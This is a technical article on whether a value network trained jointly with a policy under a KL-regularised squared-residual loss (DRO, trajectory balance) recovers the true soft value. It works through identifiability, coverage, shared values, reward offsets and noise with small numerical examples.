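# Does a value network trained jointly with a policy learn the true soft value?

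## The optimality condition that links policy and value

After a language model's initial training on text, developers often fine-tune it with reinforcement learning. The model writes a response to a prompt, and a reward function scores the response. The score might be 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one, or it might come from a second model trained on human ratings. Training then makes high-reward responses more likely. The model is called a *policy*, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability that it produces response $y$ to prompt $x$.

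Some methods train a *value network* alongside the policy. It takes the prompt and outputs a single number that estimates how good a result is attainable. One family of these methods trains both networks to reduce a single squared error, built from an equation that the best policy and its value satisfy together. The value network may not end at the right number, because changing either network can reduce this error.

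### The objective and its best policy

Training on reward alone has known costs. As Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, explain, a policy trained that way on a learned reward can settle on responses that the reward model overrates, and its responses lose variety. The standard remedy is a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before this training. For one prompt the objective is

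$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \tau \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses drawn from $\pi$, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as $\pi$ puts weight on responses that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ rarely gives. The *temperature* $\tau$ sets the strength of the KL penalty, so a large $\tau$ keeps the policy close to the reference, and a small one lets it move further away to increase reward.

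This objective has an exact solution, and a little algebra finds it. Since $r = \tau \log e^{r/\tau}$, reward and penalty fit under one logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\tau \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}}\right].$$

The denominator looks like a probability distribution except that it does not sum to one. Let $Z(x)$ be its sum over all responses, and divide by it:

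$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}}{Z(x)}, \qquad J(\pi) = \tau \log Z(x) - \tau \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

Fawkes and Hartford (2026), in *f-Trajectory Balance*, use the same rewriting. The first term of $J$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL term vanishes only at $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the best policy, and the best attainable score is

$$V^*(x) = \tau \log Z(x) = \tau \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{r(x,y)/\tau}\right].$$

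This is the *soft value*. $Z$ is the *partition function*, and $\log Z = V^*/\tau$ is the *log-partition*. The value is called "soft" because it is a softened maximum. As $\tau$ shrinks towards zero, $V^*$ approaches the highest reward the reference policy can reach, and as $\tau$ grows, $V^*$ falls towards the reference policy's mean reward. If the reference policy solves a problem half the time and the reward is 0 or 1, $V^*$ is 0.93 at $\tau = 0.1$, 0.62 at $\tau = 1$ and 0.51 at $\tau = 10$.

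### The residual and the squared loss

Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and rearranging gives the condition that links policy and value:

$$r(x,y) - V^*(x) = \tau \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The condition holds for each response separately. If a response's reward exceeds the value, the optimal policy gives it a higher probability than the reference policy does, and the excess determines how much higher.

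Now put two trainable networks, $\pi$ and $V$, where the optimal pair stood. The equation will generally fail, and the amount by which it fails is the *residual*:

$$\delta(x,y) = r(x,y) - V(x) - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, turn this into a loss called Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), which averages the squared residual over prompts and over responses drawn from a *data distribution* $\mu$:

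$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, V) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\delta(x,y)^2\right].$$

The pair $(\pi^*, V^*)$ minimises the loss because it makes every residual zero, but other pairs might minimise it too. A quantity is *identifiable* if every pair of networks that minimises the loss agrees on it. $V^*$ might not be identifiable, because raising $V$ by $c$ and lowering every $\log \pi$ by $c/\tau$ leaves every residual unchanged. Only the requirement that the policy's probabilities sum to one rules out this change, and a dataset may contain just a few of the responses in that sum. Richemond and colleagues prove that $V^*$ is identifiable when $\mu$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ give positive probability to the same responses.

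### The same loss under another name

Researchers on *generative flow networks* (GFlowNets) arrived at this loss from a different problem. They wanted a policy that builds an object in steps, such as a molecule or a string, and that produces each finished object with probability proportional to a given positive reward $R$. For this purpose Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, proposed the loss

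$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TB}} = \left(\log \frac{Z \prod_t P_F}{R \prod_t P_B}\right)^2.$$

$P_F$ is the probability of each forward step, $P_B$ is a probability over the possible previous steps, and $\log Z$ is a trainable parameter. In text generation, where the model appends one token at a time, every partial text has exactly one predecessor, so $P_B = 1$ and the product of the $P_F$ is $\pi(y \mid x)$.

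What remains is the choice of $R$. Bartoldson and colleagues set $R = \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\tau}$, the numerator of $\pi^*$, and let $Z$ depend on the prompt. Substituting, with $V = \tau \log Z$:

$$\log \frac{Z \pi}{R} = \log Z + \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - \frac{r}{\tau} = -\frac{\delta}{\tau}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{TB}} = \frac{\delta^2}{\tau^2}.$$

The trajectory balance loss is the squared residual divided by $\tau^2$. A learned log-partition and a learned value differ only by a factor of $\tau$. Bartoldson and colleagues call a network trained to output $Z$ a "value network", though they don't use one and instead estimate $\log Z$ from each batch. *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (2024) proves the corresponding result for segments of a trajectory. On these segments, the loss of path consistency learning, a 2017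 reinforcement-learning method that trains a policy and a value function together, equals the squared temperature times the GFlowNet loss. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) shows that the soft value of a state is the temperature times the logarithm of the "flow" through it.

The factor $\tau^2$ does not change the minimisers, but it does change the size of the gradients. At $\tau = 1/15$, a value used for language models, a residual of 0.1 in units of reward becomes 1.5 in the trajectory balance form, and its square is 225 times as large. Learning rates for the two forms are therefore not interchangeable.

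### Three numbers called "the value"

Much confusion about whether a network has learned "the value" comes from three quantities that share the name:

- The soft value $V^*$ depends on the prompt, the reward, the reference policy and $\tau$. It does not depend on the policy in training, so it stays put while that policy changes.
- The *on-policy soft value* is $J(\pi)$ for the current policy: its expected reward minus $\tau$ times its KL divergence from the reference.
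- The plain mean reward is the expected reward of the current policy with no penalty subtracted.

The derivation above shows that the on-policy soft value equals $V^* - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, so it never exceeds $V^*$ and reaches it only when the policy is optimal. *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (2023) proves this identity for GFlowNets at a temperature of one.

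Take a prompt that the reference policy answers correctly half the time, with a reward of 0 or 1 and $\tau = 1$. The soft value is

$$V^* = \log(0.5 \cdot e^0 + 0.5 \cdot e^1) = \log 1.859 = 0.620.$$

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference. Its mean reward is 0.5 and its KL divergence is zero, so its on-policy soft value is also 0.5. A value network that outputs 0.5 therefore matches both the mean reward and the on-policy soft value, but is 0.12 below the optimal soft value. The first two quantities differ only once the policy changes from the reference. The table gives three policies that differ only in how they split probability between correct and wrong answers.

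| Policy | Success rate | Mean reward | KL from reference | On-policy soft value | $V^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.620 |
| Optimal | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| Pushed too far | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.368 | 0.532 | 0.620 |

The last policy answers more questions correctly than the optimal policy but has a lower on-policy soft value, because its added penalty is larger than its added reward.

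Fawkes and Hartford describe how the training of the Kimi language models replaces $\tau \log Z$ in the squared loss with the mean reward of a batch, using the previous version of the policy as reference. They justify this by assuming that $\tau \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is close to zero. That assumption makes the mean reward a good estimate of the batch average of $r - \tau \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is 0.5 at the start of the example, but not of $\tau \log Z$, which is 0.620.

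### Offline and on-policy data

The loss does not specify where the responses come from. In *offline* training, the dataset is fixed in advance. Richemond and colleagues use triples of prompt, response and reward, such as logged answers with a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down. An unknown earlier policy may have written these responses. In *on-policy* training, the current policy writes fresh responses for each update, so $\mu = \pi$ and the data distribution changes with the policy.

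Many systems fall between the two. Bartoldson and colleagues use several machines to generate responses with slightly outdated copies of the policy. The responses go into a shared buffer, and another machine trains on them. All data with $\mu \neq \pi$, including offline data, are *off-policy*.

The squared loss works with all of these sources because zero residuals solve the problem for any $\mu$ with *coverage*, meaning that $\mu$ gives positive probability to every response the reference policy can produce. The source does affect the gradient. Fawkes and Hartford show that if the true $Z$ is known, the on-policy gradient of the squared loss, with the sampled responses held fixed, equals on average the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, up to a constant factor. In that case, on-policy training with the squared loss performs gradient ascent on the original objective $J$. Off-policy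 training follows a different gradient towards the same minimiser. According to *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* (2026), the sampler used in practice for GFlowNets usually depends on the current policy, although analyses with a fixed sampling distribution are simpler.

### What an error in the value does

The value network matters to the policy because it sets a threshold. A step of gradient descent on $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2$ moves the policy's parameters along

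$$\tau\, \delta(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x),$$

which pushes the probability of a sampled response up if $\delta$ is positive and down if it is negative. While the policy still equals the reference, the sign of $\delta$ is the sign of $r - V$. With $V = 0.62$ in the example, correct answers get a push of $+0.38$ and wrong ones a push of $-0.62$. If $V$ were 1.5, both pushes would be negative.

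Whether such an error does harm depends on the data. Suppose the policy has one adjustable score for "correct" and one for "wrong", and turns the two scores into probabilities that sum to one. Write $\mu_c$ and $\pi_c$ for the shares of correct answers in the data and under the policy. Working through the gradient, the value's whole contribution to the average push on the "correct" score is

$$-\tau\, V\, (\mu_c - \pi_c).$$

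On-policy, the bracket is zero and $V$ drops out. The push on the "correct" score in the example is $+0.25$ whether $V$ is 0.62 or 1.5, and the value only affects how noisy the updates are. If 80% of the logged answers are correct while the policy is still at 50%, the push is $+0.21$ with $V = 0.62$. With $V = 1.5$ it is $-0.05$, so training makes the correct answer *less* likely. Richemond and colleagues make the general point for DRO that, with off-policy data, the value does more than reduce variance, and removing it or replacing it with another function biases the policy's gradient. *Robust Scheduling with GFlowNets* (2023) similarly warns that a poorly estimated $\log Z$ can reverse the direction of the gradient.

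Some methods also use the learned value outside the loss. OREO, from *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* (2024), trains a value for every partial response and uses it to guide a search over reasoning steps at test time. PACED-RL, from *Beyond Normalization* (2026), uses the learned partition function as a running estimate of accuracy to choose training prompts.

These two uses tolerate different errors. A search compares partial answers to the same prompt, so an *offset*, an amount that depends on the prompt only, leaves their ranking unchanged. Choosing between prompts has no such protection. With rewards of 0 and 1, the soft value determines the reference policy's success rate $p$ through

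$$p = \frac{e^{V^*/\tau} - 1}{e^{1/\tau} - 1}.$$

An offset of 0.1 turns a true success rate of 50% into an estimate of 61% at $\tau = 1$ and 136% at $\tau = 0.1$.

### How the papers' symbols correspond

The papers write the same loss in several notations, and the most confusing difference is in the meaning of $\beta$. Some papers use $\beta$ for the temperature, while others, including *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) and *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), multiply the reward by it, so that it corresponds to $1/\tau$.

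| Work | Method | $\tau$ in its notation | Its counterpart of $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richemond and colleagues | DRO | $\tau$ | $V(x)$ |
| *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* | OREO | $\beta$ | $V(s_t)$, one per partial response |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony | $\beta$ | $\log Z(x) = V/\tau$, from a batch |
| Fawkes and Hartford | f-Trajectory Balance | $\beta$ | $\log Z(x) = V/\tau$, from a batch |
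| *Beyond Normalization* | PACED-RL | $\beta$ | $\log Z(x) = V/\tau$ |
| Zhu and colleagues | FlowRL | $1/\beta$, with $\beta = 15$ | $\log Z(x) = V/\tau$ |
| Liu and colleagues | GFlowRL | $1/\beta$ | $\log Z(x) = V/\tau$, from a batch |
| *Generative Flow Networks* | Path consistency and sub-trajectory balance | $\alpha$ | $\log F(s) = V/\tau$ |
| Whitammer and colleagues | Trajectory balance | none (equivalent to $\tau = 1$) | $\log Z$, one number for all objects |

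The papers differ in more than their choice of letters. GFlowNet papers use $\tau$ for a trajectory, and the residual $\delta$ in *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* has the opposite sign. Liu and colleagues first define $Z$ as a sum of $e^{\beta r}$ without the reference policy, but their loss contains $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$, so it can reach zero only if $Z$ includes the reference policy. Zhu and colleagues rescale the rewards within each group of responses to mean zero and unit standard deviation and divide log-probabilities by response length. If half the answers in a group are correct, rewards of 0 and 1 become $-1$ and $+1$, so the $\log Z$ that fits their loss is for a different reward from the verifier's.

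## When one prompt's data fix the value: a three-response example

The requirement that probabilities sum to one is the only thing that stops $V$ and $\log \pi$ from shifting in opposite directions without increasing the loss. If some responses to a prompt never appear in the data, they can take up the probability this shift frees, and the data on that prompt no longer determine its value.

### The uniqueness theorem

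Richemond and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that $(\pi^*, V^*)$ is the only minimiser of the squared loss when $\mu$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ can produce the same responses.

The proof takes a few lines. The loss is an average of squares, so it is never negative, and $(\pi^*, V^*)$ brings it to zero. Any other minimiser $(\tilde\pi, \tilde V)$ must also bring it to zero, so its residual vanishes on every response that $\mu$ can produce. Given coverage, that includes every response that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ can produce. Solving "residual equals zero" for the policy gives

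$$\tilde\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}}{e^{\tilde V(x)/\tau}}.$$

Summing both sides over all responses gives $1 = Z(x)/e^{\tilde V(x)/\tau}$, so $\tilde V(x) = \tau \log Z(x) = V^*(x)$. Putting this back into the formula gives $\tilde\pi = \pi^*$.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The loss is the population loss, an exact average over $\mu$. An average over a finite dataset is a different function with more minimisers.
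- The data distribution has coverage.
- The policy can be any probability distribution and the value any number, separately for each prompt. Otherwise zero loss may be out of reach, and the proof starts from zero loss.
- Each response has one fixed reward, with no noise.

The proof also assumes that the policy gives no probability to responses the reference policy can't produce. Language models meet this condition automatically, because their output layer gives every token some positive probability, so the reference policy can produce any string. But this also makes coverage a demanding condition, because $\mu$ must be able to produce any string too. A system that discards unlikely tokens before each draw, as many text generators do, violates coverage.

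### Taking responses out of the data

This calculation for an invented prompt with three possible responses shows what happens without coverage. Let the reference policy give the responses probabilities $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$, with rewards $(1, 0, 0)$ and $\tau = 1$. Then $Z = 0.5e + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.859$, $V^* = 0.620$, and the optimal policy is $(0.731, 0.161, 0.108)$.

Suppose the dataset contains only the first response. The loss is zero as soon as

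$$\pi(y_1) = 0.5\, e^{1 - V}.$$

The only constraint on $V$ is that a probability cannot exceed 1, so $V$ must be at least $1 + \log 0.5 = 0.307$. The loss is zero at $V = 1$, where the policy stays at the reference, and also at $V = 2$, where the probability of the rewarded response falls from 0.5 to 0.184.

With the second response added to the data, the first two probabilities must be $0.5\,e^{1-V}$ and $0.3\,e^{-V}$. Their ratio does not depend on $V$, so the odds between the two responses are fixed at 4.53 to 1, as under the optimal policy. Their combined probability is still not fixed, because the requirement that it be at most 1 only gives a lower bound, $V \geq \log(0.5e + 0.3) = 0.506$.

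| Responses in the data | $V$ | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.620 | 0.731 | 0.161 | 0.108 |
| First only | 0.307 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 0.500 | second and third share 0.500 | |
| First only | 2 | 0.184 | second and third share 0.816 | |
| First two | 0.506 | 0.819 | 0.181 | 0 |
| First two | 1 | 0.500 | 0.110 | 0.390 |
| First two | 2 | 0.184 | 0.041 | 0.775 |

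Every row has zero loss, although a policy with an ordinary output layer can only approach the rows that contain zeros. In the last row, the rewarded response has lost almost two thirds of its probability, and a response that has no reward and is absent from the data has risen from 0.2 to 0.775.

The same argument works for any prompt. Let $S$ be the set of responses in the data. Zero loss fixes $\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{(r(y) - V)/\tau}$ for each $y$ in $S$, and these probabilities sum to at most 1, so

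$$V \;\geq\; V_S := \tau \log \sum_{y \in S} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\tau}.$$

The responses outside $S$ receive the rest of the probability, $1 - e^{(V_S - V)/\tau}$. $V$ has no upper bound while at least one response is missing from $S$. Since $V_S$ leaves out part of the sum in $Z$, it lies below $V^*$, so the true value is always among the solutions, but the data do not identify it.

For real text, the bound is so loose that a finite dataset of long responses barely constrains the level of $V$ through it. For example, a 100-token answer whose tokens have a geometric mean probability of one half under the reference policy has a log-probability of about $-69$. With a reward of 1 and $\tau = 1$, the bound is $V \geq -68$, and ten such answers raise it by only 2.3.

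Coverage makes the minimiser unique, but if a response has very low probability in the data, the loss may constrain $V$ only weakly. Suppose the three responses have data probabilities $(0.6, 0.399, 0.001)$. The theorem applies, so $V^*$ is the unique minimiser. Yet the wrong value $V = 1$, paired with the policy $(0.500, 0.110, 0.390)$, has a loss of only 0.0014, compared with 0.12 for the correct value paired with the reference policy. The only non-zero residual belongs to the response that makes up a thousandth of the data, so correcting the value can reduce the loss only slightly.

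*The Importance of Online Data* (2024), which studies related methods, defines *global coverage* as an upper bound on the ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\mu(y \mid x)$ over all prompts and responses. For the optimal policy in the example with a rare third response, that ratio reaches about 108. The paper shows that global coverage is necessary for offline methods that learn by contrasting responses, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. A weaker, local condition suffices for online reinforcement learning.

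DPO contrasts two responses to the same prompt, which cancels the value and determines only their relative odds. When coverage fails, the squared loss with a free value network also determines only the relative odds, here 4.53 to 1. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) report that methods trained on relative rewards often lower the probabilities of both responses in a pair, and the probability drifts to responses outside the data. They argue that absolute rewards prevent this by giving each response a fixed target, but this requires a known value. If $V$ can move, the target $r - V$ moves with it, and the last row of the table shows the same drift under absolute rewards.

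### One response per prompt

DRO was designed for logs in which each prompt has a single response and a rating, and these are the logs that constrain the value least. With one response $y$ for prompt $x$, the choice

$$V(x) = r(x,y), \qquad \pi = \pi_{\text{ref}}$$

gives zero loss. It always satisfies the lower bound, which is $r + \tau \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ here and cannot exceed $r$. The value network has memorised the ratings and the policy has learned nothing from them.

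With one response per prompt, the loss cannot even rank two policies, because setting $V(x) = r(x,y) - \tau \log[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$ makes the residual zero for any policy. Richemond and colleagues meet the same difficulty when they try to eliminate the value network. Minimising over $V$ first leaves a loss on the policy alone, equal to half the variance of $r - \tau \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ across responses to the same prompt. Estimating that variance takes at least two responses per prompt, which would turn the method into one that compares pairs.

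This is consistent with Theorem 1, which is about the population, where every prompt has infinitely many draws from $\mu(\cdot \mid x)$. A log with one response per prompt can leave $V(x)$ undetermined for every prompt in it, even if the responses come from a distribution with perfect coverage. The DRO experiments don't show what happens when every prompt has only one response, because Richemond and colleagues' dataset allows several responses to share a prompt.

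### Sharing the value across prompts

A real value network computes $V(x)$ from the prompt's text with parameters shared across prompts, so it cannot freely set a separate value for each one. Similar prompts get similar values unless training runs long enough for the network to memorise the differences. This restriction lets the policy learn from one response per prompt.

Take two copies, A and B, of the three-response prompt. The log contains the rewarded response for A and the second response, with reward 0, for B. Two free values would settle at 1 and 0 and leave the policy unchanged. If both prompts must have the same value $c$, that solution disappears. Zero loss now requires

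$$\log\frac{\pi_A(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)} - \log\frac{\pi_B(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} = \frac{1 - 0}{\tau} = 1.$$

With $c = 0.5$, the probability of the rewarded response rises from 0.5 to 0.824, and the probability of the unrewarded one falls from 0.3 to 0.182. The policy has learned from a comparison between answers to different prompts.

The data still do not fix the level of the value, because any $c \geq 0.307$ gives zero loss. At $c = 2$, for example, both responses lose probability. To fix the level, the policy must also be shared across the prompts. If both networks treat A and B as the same prompt, the two logged responses count as responses to one prompt, and the bound rises to 0.506. A third copy of the prompt, with the third response logged, fixes the value at 0.620. So one response per prompt can be enough to identify a prompt's value when there are enough similar prompts,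 assuming that prompts the networks treat alike have the same $V^*$.

The restriction introduces bias wherever that assumption fails. A simple example uses a single constant $c$ as the value for two prompts, an easy one that the reference policy answers correctly 90% of the time and a hard one that it answers correctly 10% of the time. Rewards are 0 or 1, $\tau = 1$, the data come from the reference policy with full coverage, and the policy is free on each prompt. Minimising the loss over the policy and $c$ gives $c = 0.67$.

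| Prompt | $V^*$ | Optimal success rate | Success rate with shared constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.935 | 0.961 | 0.954 |
| Hard | 0.159 | 0.232 | 0.460 |

The easy prompt is barely affected. On the hard prompt the constant is 0.51 too high, so the loss pushes down both correct and wrong answers. Wrong answers make up 90% of the data and are pushed down most, which moves probability to the correct answer far beyond the optimum. The success rate is 46%, but the KL penalty is so large that the regularised objective on this prompt is 0.03, below the 0.10 of the untrained reference policy. If the prompt also had unseen responses, some of the displaced probability would go to them instead.

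Richemond and colleagues bound this kind of error in general. Let $\pi_V$ be the policy that minimises the loss for a fixed value $V$, and let $V^{\pi_V}$ be the value that would fit that policy best. Then

$$\left|\log \frac{\pi_V(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}\right| \;\leq\; \frac{2}{\tau}\, \max_{y}\left|\bigl(V^{\pi_V}(x) - V(x)\bigr)\left(1 - \frac{\pi_V(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\right)\right|.$$

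The bound multiplies the error in the value by the mismatch between policy and data. It is zero when the data match the policy, consistent with the earlier finding that the value drops out of the average on-policy update, and it grows without limit for responses that are rare in the data. A corollary is that using a constant for the value recovers the optimal policy when $V^*$ is the same for every prompt.

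They describe Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), their main competitor for data with one rating per response, as a method that assumes a constant partition function across a batch. KTO's mechanism differs slightly from a constant $V$ in a squared residual. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for each response with a reference point $z_0$, a rough estimate of the policy's KL divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and passes the difference through an S-shaped curve. It computes one $z_0$ for each small batch by pairing each prompt with another prompt's response, and passes no gradient through it. The label alone determines whether training raises or lowers a response's probability, and $z_0$ affects only how strongly.

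As a result, KTO doesn't account for how hard a prompt is. At the start of training, the squared loss with the true values would push a correct answer by $1 - 0.935 = 0.065$ on the easy prompt and by $1 - 0.159 = 0.841$ on the hard one. KTO pushes both answers equally because they have the same probability ratio and reference point. The advantage is that KTO has no free value that could absorb the ratings. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B on one response per prompt, which cut their data by 72%. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the dataset's own answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO trained on pairs. The margins of error overlap, so the result doesn't show that KTO is better, but the policy clearly learned from single responses.

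There is less evidence on how much a constant value hurts training with a squared loss. Richemond and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter model for 10,000 steps with separate policy and value networks. With multiple values per batch, its answers beat the starting model's in 76.6% of comparisons, compared with 72.1% with a single value. In one place they describe the multiple-value setting as a value for every token, so the gap may not come only from differences between prompts. They also tried dropping the value network and measuring the variance across a batch of different prompts, which amounts to subtracting a shared average. That version still beat the starting model but did worse than the one with a learned value.

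Another way to make a constant harmless is to change the reward until the constant is correct. Matrenok and colleagues replace each reward by its quantile, the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. If rewards are continuous, these quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the prompt. Then every prompt has the same soft value,

$$V^* = \tau \log\left[\tau\left(e^{1/\tau} - 1\right)\right],$$

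which is about 0.77 at $\tau = 0.1$. There is nothing left for a value network to learn. But the new reward has a different optimal policy, and rewards of 0 and 1 produce ties that break the even spread, so such rewards need a separate calculation.

Even a correct value does not determine where displaced probability should go. In one dataset used by Matrenok and colleagues, preferred responses had an average quantile of 0.91 and rejected ones 0.45. At $\tau = 0.1$, the threshold of 0.77 lies between the two, and training raised the probability of preferred responses and lowered that of rejected ones. For $\tau$ of 0.01 and below, the threshold exceeds 0.95, and both groups lost probability. They report that models trained with small $\tau$ improved quickly and later degraded sharply, and suspect that uncontrolled movement of probability to other responses was the cause.

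### Offsets in the reward

Some errors in the reward do no damage to the policy. Suppose a grader adds an amount $c(x)$ to the reward of every response to a prompt, perhaps because it is lenient on that topic. Then

$$\tau \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{(r + c(x))/\tau}\right] = V^*(x) + c(x).$$

The soft value shifts by exactly $c(x)$. The optimal policy stays the same because the factor $e^{c(x)/\tau}$ cancels between the numerator and denominator of the formula for $\pi^*$. With rewards $(1.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ instead of $(1, 0, 0)$, the three-response prompt has a soft value of 1.120 and the same optimal policy.

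A value network that can adapt to each prompt absorbs the whole offset. It then learns the correct soft value for the reward it was given, but that value is a poor guide to how hard the prompt is. With a constant value, an offset that varies between prompts becomes an error in $V$ and distorts the policy, just as differences in difficulty do. Quantile rewards remove the offset beforehand, because adding the same amount to all the responses' rewards does not change their order. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a related result for KTO's model of human judgement. If the reference point stays fixed, an offset changes how much people value each response but not the optimal policy.

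Offsets also matter in the reverse problem of inferring rewards from behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut, 2025) explains that the policy leaves the offsets undetermined, so one needs an extra normalisation to fix them.

Richemond and colleagues normalise rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 over the whole dataset. Subtracting the mean shifts every value equally and doesn't change the optimal policy, but dividing by the standard deviation $s$ does, because it has the same effect as multiplying the temperature by $s$.

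### Noise in the reward

Ratings from people, and from some reward models, vary between repeated judgements of the same response. Write the observed reward as $r(x,y) + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ averages zero for each response. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\delta + \varepsilon)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\varepsilon^2\right].$$

The cross term vanishes, and the last term depends on neither network. The minimum of the population loss is no longer zero, but $(\pi^*, V^*)$ is still the only minimizer under coverage. This holds even if the noise is larger for some responses than for others.

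This is an advantage of fitting the value by regression over computing it from the definition. Averaging $e^{r/\tau}$ over noisy rewards gives too much weight to lucky draws. Normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ adds $\sigma^2/(2\tau)$ to the computed value. For $\sigma = 0.5$, that is 0.125 at $\tau = 1$ and 1.25 at $\tau = 0.1$, the latter more than the whole range of a 0-to-1 reward. The two approaches also differ on thumbs-up data. If half of users like an answer, the squared loss gives it a reward of 0.5, while the exponential average at $\tau = 1$ gives it 0.620.

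The advantage depends on having repeated ratings, or on networks that smooth over similar cases. Suppose the first response in the example has a true reward of 1, but its single rating is equally likely to be 1.5 or 0.5. The other two ratings are exact. A free policy and value then fit the rating, including its noise. If the rating is 1.5, the value is 1.008 and the probability of the first response is 0.818. If it is 0.5, they are 0.281 and 0.622. The true figures are 0.620 and 0.731. The two values average 0.645, so averaging over many repetitions would still overestimate the true value. With only one response for the prompt, the solution $V(x) = r(x,y) + \varepsilon$ also includes the noise.

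Matrenok and colleagues rely on this tolerance for noise. They estimate each quantile from a few reference responses, 1 to 20 in their experiments. With one reference response, the estimate is either 0 or 1, which is extremely noisy but correct on average. On a dataset of responses from a stronger model, one reference response per prompt was enough for some of their best results. When the training responses came from the reference policy itself, more reference responses steadily improved performance. The noise is partly correlated, because all training responses to a prompt share the same reference responses. One unusually good reference response lowers the estimated quantiles of many training responses together, and with a constant value this shared noise can only average out across prompts.

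## What the value network fits while the policy is still wrong

Identifiability concerns pairs of policy and value networks that minimise the loss. Before the policy reaches its optimum, the value that best fits the data generally differs from $V^*$.

### The fitted value and its error

Hold the policy fixed and write $g(x,y) = r(x,y) - \tau \log[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$. The residual is $g - V$, so the best value for a prompt is the number with the smallest average squared distance from $g$. That number is the mean:

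$$V^{\pi}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y) - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

This is the *fitted value*, in the notation of Richemond and colleagues. For any other value, the loss on the prompt splits into two parts:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[(g - V)^2\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_{\mu}(g) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(V - V^{\pi})^2.$$

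Training the value can remove only the second part. Unlike the optimal pair, the fitted value is unique even when responses are missing from the data, because here the policy can't adjust to compensate for a change in $V$.

To compare it with $V^*$, replace the reward using the optimality condition, $r = V^* + \tau \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The reference policy cancels, leaving $g = V^* + \tau(\log \pi^* - \log \pi)$. Averaging over the data gives

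$$V^{\pi} - V^* = \tau\, \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\log \pi^* - \log \pi] = \tau\left[\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi) - \mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi^*)\right].$$

The first equality is a step in one of Richemond and colleagues' proofs, and adding and subtracting $\log \mu$ gives the second. The value's error is therefore $\tau$ times the policy's average error in log probability on the data. The fitted value is too high if the policy gives the logged responses too little probability on average, and too low if it gives them too much.

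Small errors per token add up over a long response. If the policy's log-probability is too low by 0.001 per token on average, the log error over 1,000 tokens is 1, and the fitted value is too high by $\tau$. At $\tau = 0.1$ the offset is 0.1, which was enough to turn a success rate of 50% into an estimate of 136%.

The identity also holds after training has finished. If the policy network is too limited to represent $\pi^*$, its remaining log error stays in the value however long training runs, unless that error averages to zero on the data.

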